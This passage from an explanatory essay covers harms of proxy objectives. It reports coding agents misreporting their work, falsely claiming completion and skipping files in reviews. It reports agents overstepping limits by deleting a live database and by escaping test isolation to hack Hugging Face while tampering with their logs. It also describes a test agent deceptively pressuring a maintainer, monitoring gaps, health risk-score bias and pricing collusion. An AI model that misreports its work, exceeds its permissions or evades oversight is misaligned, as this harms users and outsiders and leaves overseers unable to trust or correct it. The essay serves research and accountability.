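| Misreading what the developer meant | 27.0% | Adding endless scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Announcing a deployment that had failed |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expects the wrong answer |
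| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming old settings for errors in the current code |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changing slides when asked a question about them |
| Running malformed commands | 2.9% | Using syntax that the computer's command line rejects |

One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. When the developer used the feature, it failed because the database was missing a required column.

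The most common cause was the agent failing to follow a clear instruction (36.5% of episodes). Other causes were vague or incomplete instructions from the developer (15.4%), the agent acting before looking at enough of the project (11.1%), and the agent expanding the task (9.5%). Less often, the agent lost track of earlier context (4.3%) or put its default habits ahead of an explicit request (2.4%). In 26.9% of episodes, and nearly half of those involving misreporting, the cause was unclear from the logs. Tang and colleagues suggest training rewards as one explanation, but these labels only describe what went wrong in a session and cannot establish that a reward was responsible.

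In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly after agents had exceeded their authority.

The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3.0%, the agent corrected itself. The count excludes agents that corrected themselves before anyone complained, so the last figure is poor evidence that agents rarely catch their own mistakes. Developers may also have fixed many of the other problems without mentioning it in the conversation.

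Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken rules and false self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards favour correct code and apparent completion, while obedience and honest reporting are harder to measure. This fits the multitask model, in which effort goes to whatever is measured.

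False reports can make up a growing share of the total even as their number falls. If the total halved while false reports rose from 20% to 25% of it, there would be 37.5% fewer false reports. The growth in their share is also less certain than the growth in broken rules, because it was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line. Command-line sessions had more false reports and were concentrated in the later months, which could explain part of the overall rise.

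### False claims that nobody challenges

Like thumbs ratings, a count of objections misses falsehoods that people still believe. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by sampling reports from SWE-chat whether or not anyone had complained, and comparing each with the agent's own records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

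That figure includes minor errors, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true. The sample comes from early adopters working on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ. But according to Rogero, the research group Transluce also found high rates of overselling in SWE-chat.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin in isolation, with a simulated version of the program it had to work with, and told the user that it should start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

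*AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building and improving other agents, then compared their final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Another 21 reports admitted partial work or failure, and none of them contradicted the records. Honest mistakes should sometimes make an agent report less than it achieved. The numbers are small, but the errors went in the direction we would expect if agents were rewarded for appearing to succeed.

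Smyth and colleagues tested whether overselling also hides problems that matter. They planted defects in sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and asked 12 models to review the files. The files were short enough for each model to read in full, and the instructions asked the models to report what they had reviewed. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files.

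When agents falsely claimed that their reviews were complete, they missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% when they opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77%, but their users would have known to look further. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to everyday coding.

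### What checking and rework cost

The harm that researchers have measured best is the time it takes to deal with a false claim after someone notices it. Yang and colleagues found that this took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded time (median 5.6 minutes). The recorded time covers only the agent's responses and commands, not the time the developer spent reading, testing and deciding what to write, which probably costs more.

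Developers also have to check the reports that turn out to be accurate. In a survey of about 200 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% said problems in agents' code were difficult to spot because the code looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount agents produce. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they understood code less well when they had not written it. After asking an agent for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts of the code.

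*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that only 44% of the code agents wrote in SWE-chat survived into the versions developers saved. Some of the other 56% was still useful, since a developer may try several approaches before choosing one. The time saved on a first task can also be lost later. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent.

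Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues estimate how much money these problems cost, and a company's bill for agents is a poor guide to what went wrong. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tracked 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks, measuring their usage in tokens, the small pieces of text for which AI providers charge. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of commits (saved code changes) was only about 10% higher. Engineers also used agents for research and planning, so the extra usage was not necessarily wasted, but a company can't tell from the bill whether it paid for useful planning or for an hour spent correcting a false report.

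Defects that reach users are an externality, because users had no part in the decision to trust the agent. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that projects had accepted, and found that acceptance did not reliably indicate good code. Most of the problems were poor design that makes code harder to maintain, while bugs were less common but often severe. None of the studies discussed here measured whether an agent's false claim of completion led to losses for users.

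An error in an agent's report can spread well beyond the first reader when others trust it. An agent that resumes a long job often relies on an earlier agent's notes and may never recheck them. In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered an older version. Anyone relying on that report would have thought the fix was running.

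### Whether agents are still worth using

An agent that sometimes overstates what it has done can still save time. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, or one hour to delegate and check. If 37% of reports contain a false claim, and each false claim takes two more hours to sort out, the average delegated job takes 1.74 hours. The agent saves time unless delegating and checking take more than about 3.25 hours. These figures hold only if the developer catches every false claim, and one that gets through could take far more than two hours to sort out.

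Experiments disagree about how much time people save in practice. *Beyond Code Generation* cites three randomized field experiments involving 4,867 developers, in which AI assistance increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. That count is itself a proxy and could miss later rework. Agarwal and colleagues cite a smaller randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster, which shows that developers' own impressions are an unreliable guide to the savings.

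The evidence on bugs is more favourable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' contributions introduce bugs about as often as people's, and often less. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) identified the last change to a file before a human bug fix. Three agents had each made that change only 33% to 56% as often as their share of all changes would predict. But neither study assigned tasks at random, and people may give agents easier work. Developers may also have lowered the bug rate by catching many errors before accepting the code.

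*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is no longer worthwhile because AI reviewers will leave increasingly few defects for people to find. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code. The prediction could come true, but reviewing agents can also overstate what they have done. When Smyth and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work, the agents often claimed to have reviewed files they had not opened.

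Automatic checks of the agent's records would be a better reason to reduce human review. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were correct. Developers could use it to decide which claims to check themselves. They could also use it as a reward in training, but Yang and colleagues warn that agents might then learn to evade it.

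## Agents that overstep limits to complete a task

An agent oversteps when it exceeds its permissions, or damages other things, to finish a task. It can do this and still report accurately what it did. Checking an agent's report against its records can expose a false claim, but by then the agent may already have deleted a database or broken into another company's servers.

### Why an agent may work around a limit

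Training that rewards a passing result also reinforces any rule-breaking that helped produce it. The score does not reflect whether the agent used a password it happened to find or deleted someone else's files, unless someone has built a check for that.

Penalties help only if the grader detects the violation. Suppose an agent is stuck and gets no points for stopping. If it works around a permission restriction, it finishes the task 40% of the time, for one point, and the grader detects one violation in ten. The workaround then scores an average of 0.4 points minus a tenth of the penalty, so stopping scores better only if the penalty is more than four times the reward for finishing.

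Giving the agent half a point for stopping would work even without a penalty. But the agent would then also score higher by giving up on any task it had less than an even chance of solving honestly. To avoid that, the grader has to know which tasks are impossible, and the people who set the tasks may not know.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in training that was asked to recreate a software package. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. It had written beforehand that there might be a "grading integrity issue" but went ahead.

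### Losses in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent wrote that it had ignored his instruction and that he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

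Lemkin got his records back, so his lasting losses were time and trust. If he had believed the agent's false statement about recovery, it could have harmed him more than the deletion. The agent said it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The agent clearly overstepped its limits, but it is a guess that a training reward led it to do so.

A loss from the same month shows the difference between overstepping and a simple mistake. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, proceeded as if it existed, and overwrote the files while moving them. It then told Gupta that it had lost his data. The agent had permission to move the files but was wrong about the state of his computer.

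Both accounts come from the users involved, and many others have posted similar ones. Such losses still seem rare in everyday coding, since Tang and colleagues found only a handful of cases where the damage was hard to reverse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented harm to outsiders began with a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company wanted to measure how well its models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, and ran the test without some of the protections in its products.

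OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and then got onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of some of its servers over a weekend. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, also took part.

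KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it publicly took responsibility two days later.

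### What the agents were after

METR infers that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. Many news accounts instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, and Hugging Face's investigation also suggested this, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

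OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. The agents caused the damage because of how they expected to be scored, and OpenAI concludes that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of the tasks were impossible, although ExploitGym's creators had not intended this. OpenAI also found that some agents turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on reasoning.

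The evidence that training helped cause the July incident is circumstantial. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident.

The agents understood the rules. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." A second stopped because its instructions did not cover real outside systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage joined in.

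METR's account of the motive is more convincing than the simpler explanation that the agents wanted to steal answers, because they already had the answers. But it is still an inference from what the agents wrote. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they say these AI readers were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found only small trials of tampering, in about 7% of the transcripts, but could not rule out that it had missed others.

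### Costs to people outside the test

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. Xinhua adds that they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face staff worked around the clock, and the company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and report the attack to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which gave them a little of the work too.

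Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

Besides affecting Hugging Face, the agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. METR says the agents did not compromise Modal's own systems.

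None of these accounts includes a dollar estimate of the damage to outsiders. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits during its six days, which gives some indication of how expensive such incidents are to understand. OpenAI, which had chosen to run the test, supplied those credits and also delayed its own training runs. Hugging Face and the Modal customer had no part in the decision to run the test, so their costs were an externality.

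OpenAI's products appear much less likely to do this. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The figure comes from OpenAI itself and covers one kind of task.

The attack belongs with the harms of AI in use, even though it came from a test. Hugging Face was serving real customers, and one of the models that attacked it is available to the public. Developers also run agents internally for long periods before selling them, so a system can harm people who had no chance to buy it or agree to its terms.

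### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues, as economists do about externalities, that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

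The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. In its complaint, the state mentions attacks on informational websites, databases of widely used code, and foreign government databases containing health information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

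California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for instance one for each person misled. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and orders that would force OpenAI to change how it works. Those orders probably matter more than the penalties.

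The nuisance claim may be the harder one to win. Public nuisance law protects rights that a community or a large number of people share, and the documented costs of the July attack fell mostly on a few companies. The state responds that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI did give METR unusual access, and much of the public evidence against the company exists because of it, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

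### A British test that reached a real person

Other developers' models have overstepped too. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. Stokel-Walker writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

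In the worst case, a Mythos agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but a volunteer still had to deal with a deceptive agent from someone else's experiment.

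### Human decisions behind "rogue" agents

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that headlines about these incidents, which often describe the agents as having gone rogue, hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker. In its complaint, California makes the same objection to science-fiction talk of "rogue" systems.

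There is plenty of evidence for this objection. OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards. It had software for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not use it on these runs. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

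The British institute's choices also contributed. It deliberately gave its agents internet access, switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and misconfigured some of the prompts, and it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. In Lemkin's case, the developers had built a product that let an agent delete a live database despite an instruction to change nothing.

Permissions made the agents' actions possible but do not fully explain them. OpenAI told its models to hack a particular piece of software, and many of them attacked another company after writing that this was out of bounds. In some of the British runs, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that the problem seems stubborn because it appears in several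 developers' models. He says developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it but have not managed to.

Mitchell is right about responsibility, and Hobbhahn is right that better isolation would solve only part of the problem. An agent that treats permissions as obstacles will keep looking for gaps in them, and the next gap may be in a customer's system that the developer does not control. Still, companies can fix isolation soonest, and it protects outsiders whatever an agent has learned.

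OpenAI says it is working on both. It has tightened the isolation of its test systems and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also making more use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders will have to recognise impossible tasks, which ExploitGym could not always do.

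## Risk scores and pricing software

OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but software sometimes harms other people even when it produces exactly the number its operator asked for. This can happen with the risk scores that health systems and insurers use to ration care, and with programs that set rents and petrol prices.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to score patients and find those who need the extra care most. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million Americans a year.

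*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. The researchers had its inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely see all of these together. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The software used one year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

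The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who checked the score only against later spending would have found little sign of bias.

Health records, however, showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

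The gap arose because the health system spent less on equally ill Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to incur the same costs and get the same score.

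The developer chose to predict spending, which was easy to find in insurance claims, and the software predicted it well. A more accurate model would not have removed the racial bias. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The fault differs from the one in the multitask model because nobody moved effort away from unmeasured work.

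### What changing the label achieved

A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict. To see how much the choice of label matters, the researchers trained three models on the hospital's data in the same way but with different labels, then compared the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

| Label | Black patients in top group | Share of all spending in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
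|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The health system would have kept most, though not all, of its ability to find expensive patients.

The paper's summary gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation using the original commercial score. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. The 46.5% therefore indicates how far the score was from real illness. A hospital that changed the label could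 achieve a result closer to 26.7%.

Doctors had the final say on many patients but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the company that made the software, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version. The 84% reduction is a result on past data and does not measure any change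 in patients' care.

The study also didn't estimate how many people became sicker because they missed a place in the programme. It provides strong evidence that the score ranked equally ill people differently, which is morally objectionable in itself, but weaker evidence about the resulting harm to their health.

Researchers have since used the case to test ways of finding and handling bad labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which risk factors a model should include when its label is a poor proxy for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. That would help hospitals with few records. But a health system must also be willing to change the label, and these programmes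 exist partly to reduce spending.

### UnitedHealth's predicted nursing stays

A pending lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns a score that may have been used to end patients' care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, including stays in nursing facilities. The patients in the case belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government health cover, mainly for older Americans. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that a naviHealth tool called nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

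Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which began in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from this claim, but it covers only the denials that patients challenged, and the few patients who appealed may well have had the strongest cases. KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care* suggests that reversal rates may also be high because insurers prefer to give in before an appeal reaches an independent reviewer,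 where losing would hurt the plan's official quality rating.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a planning aid and does not decide who gets coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. Only a physician can deny care, after reviewing the patient's records against Medicare's rules, and about 122 physicians do this work.

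The court has not yet decided which account is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, but the plaintiffs say software made them.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the savings the company expected from naviHealth, and how it paid and evaluated care coordinators. It let the company withhold the source code and data. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, with a trial possible from about December 6, 2027. These dates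 may have changed, because in a September *Scheduling Order* (2026) the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

### Whether the prediction was at fault

How long similar patients stayed is a proxy for how long one patient needs care. A prediction based on this proxy will be too short for many patients, even if it is right on average. That need not hurt anyone if staff treat the prediction as a forecast and look at how the patient is doing.

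Managers allegedly turned the forecast into a target. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the tool predicts 17 days each for two patients who need 12 and 30, staff can meet the target by discharging both on day 17, but the second patient leaves 13 days too early.

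If that account is accurate, the target did more harm than the prediction, and a better model would have fixed only part of the problem. The case would then count as harm from a proxy objective, because a score determined how staff treated patients. It would not count if physicians made every denial independently, as UnitedHealth says they did.

The rise in denials does not settle this. According to the Minnesota order, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth started using the new managers and the new software at the same time. An insurer can also deny more claims without any software, particularly if it expects few patients to appeal. The contract claims may not answer the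 question either, since the plaintiffs could win by proving that physicians did not make the decisions, even if the predictions were good.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

A pricing program's score is usually profit, which its operator does want to raise. The harm falls on customers if rival programs learn to stop competing. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) defines algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms in a competitive market learning to charge more than the competitive price, and dates the idea to around 2015.

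Rival firms would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. Human cartels deal with this by making an agreement and punishing anyone who breaks it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at something similar on their own.

They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each possible price, given the prices in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

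new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

The programs nevertheless settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over the following rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to avoid undercutting because it brought a brief gain followed by a price war.

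An invented example shows why this works. Two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 at the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,500 that day. If its rival never responds, undercutting always pays. But if the rival's response leaves both stations earning $600 a day for the next two days, the station that undercut earns $2,700 over three days instead of $3,000.

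Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of zero means full competition, and 100% means that the firms earn as much as they would under a single owner. If the high price in the example is also the monopoly price, stations averaging $940 a day have a profit gain of 85%. The average was about the same when two programs competed in the researchers' main setting, and it fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

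The response to the forced price cut is important evidence because programs can also end up with high prices if they stop experimenting before discovering that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers are overcharged either way, but a program that stopped experimenting too early has not learned to punish its rivals, and a competitor that starts undercutting it may take its customers.

### Long training and similar rivals

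Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, during which costs, customers and competitors would all change. At one change a minute, they would take about a year. Firms can train a program in a simulation first, but it would then learn to respond to simulated competitors.

Most experiments also use nearly identical programs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real firms differ in ways that make high prices harder to sustain, such as how much weight their software gives to future profit and how much data it has on rivals' past prices. In the petrol example, a program that counts each day's profit at 95% of the day before would lose more from the price war ($741) than it would gain from undercutting ($500). At 50%, it would lose only $300, so it would undercut,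 and one such program may be enough to bring prices down for everyone.

*Institutional AI* (2026) similarly notes that the stability of high prices among Q-learning programs depends on timing and on what each program can observe. These are good reasons not to assume that any two pricing programs will collude, but the risk is harder to dismiss in markets where a few sellers watch each other's prices all day or buy the same software.

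### Language models that set prices

Language models could make long training unnecessary because they already contain a good deal of business knowledge before they set their first price. Companies have begun to use related tools. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* mentions Delta Air Lines' announcement that it is using generative AI to set some domestic fares.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes a study by Fish and colleagues (2026) in which language models set prices over many rounds in a simulated market. The study tested whether the models would reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, and they quickly did. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the models' concern about starting a price war appeared to be part of the reason.

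A firm could therefore help raise prices in its market unintentionally through the way it words a request to earn more. This would be difficult for regulators because they would find no messages between competitors and perhaps nothing suspicious in the instructions. But because the wording affects prices, firms might be able to reduce the problem by changing it.

Firms can avoid competition by dividing up a market as well as by keeping prices high. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models did this without communicating directly, each specializing in some of the market's several products. It also cites Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit biases in customers' AI shopping assistants. This harmed the customers even though nobody had made an agreement.

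All these markets are simulated. The experiments show that independent programs can learn to avoid competing, but not how often they do so in real markets, where new sellers can enter and managers can overrule the software.

### German petrol stations

Germany's petrol stations provide some of the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public list showed which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. About 30% had sudden changes in several measures within the same four weeks, mostly around the middle of 2017, and the researchers treated these stations as adopters.

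A station might buy the software when local conditions were already changing, so a simple comparison between adopters and other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station. They compared margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

In a 2021 version of the study by Assad and colleagues, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. This counts against the idea that the software simply got better at predicting what customers would pay, since stations without competitors should have gained from that too.

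Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 version of their paper that, in areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The 28% is a rise in the margin, not in the price at the pump. A station that had been earning 8 cents a litre would now earn about 10.2 cents, which is a large increase for the station but adds little to what each driver pays.

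We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude more cautiously that the software may have softened competition. The study inferred from prices who had adopted the software and did not examine the programs, so it cannot show that they punished price cuts as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. Brands may also have changed other parts of their strategy when they bought the software, and those changes could have affected margins.

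The study also gives some support to the view that pricing software is often harmless, since margins did not rise where a station had no competitor or where only one of two competing stations adopted the software. Such software can also lower prices. It may detect unsold stock or empty flats before a manager does and recommend a discount, and it makes matching a competitor's offer easier. The effect on customers therefore depends on who else is using the software and what data it has.

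### RealPage and rivals' data

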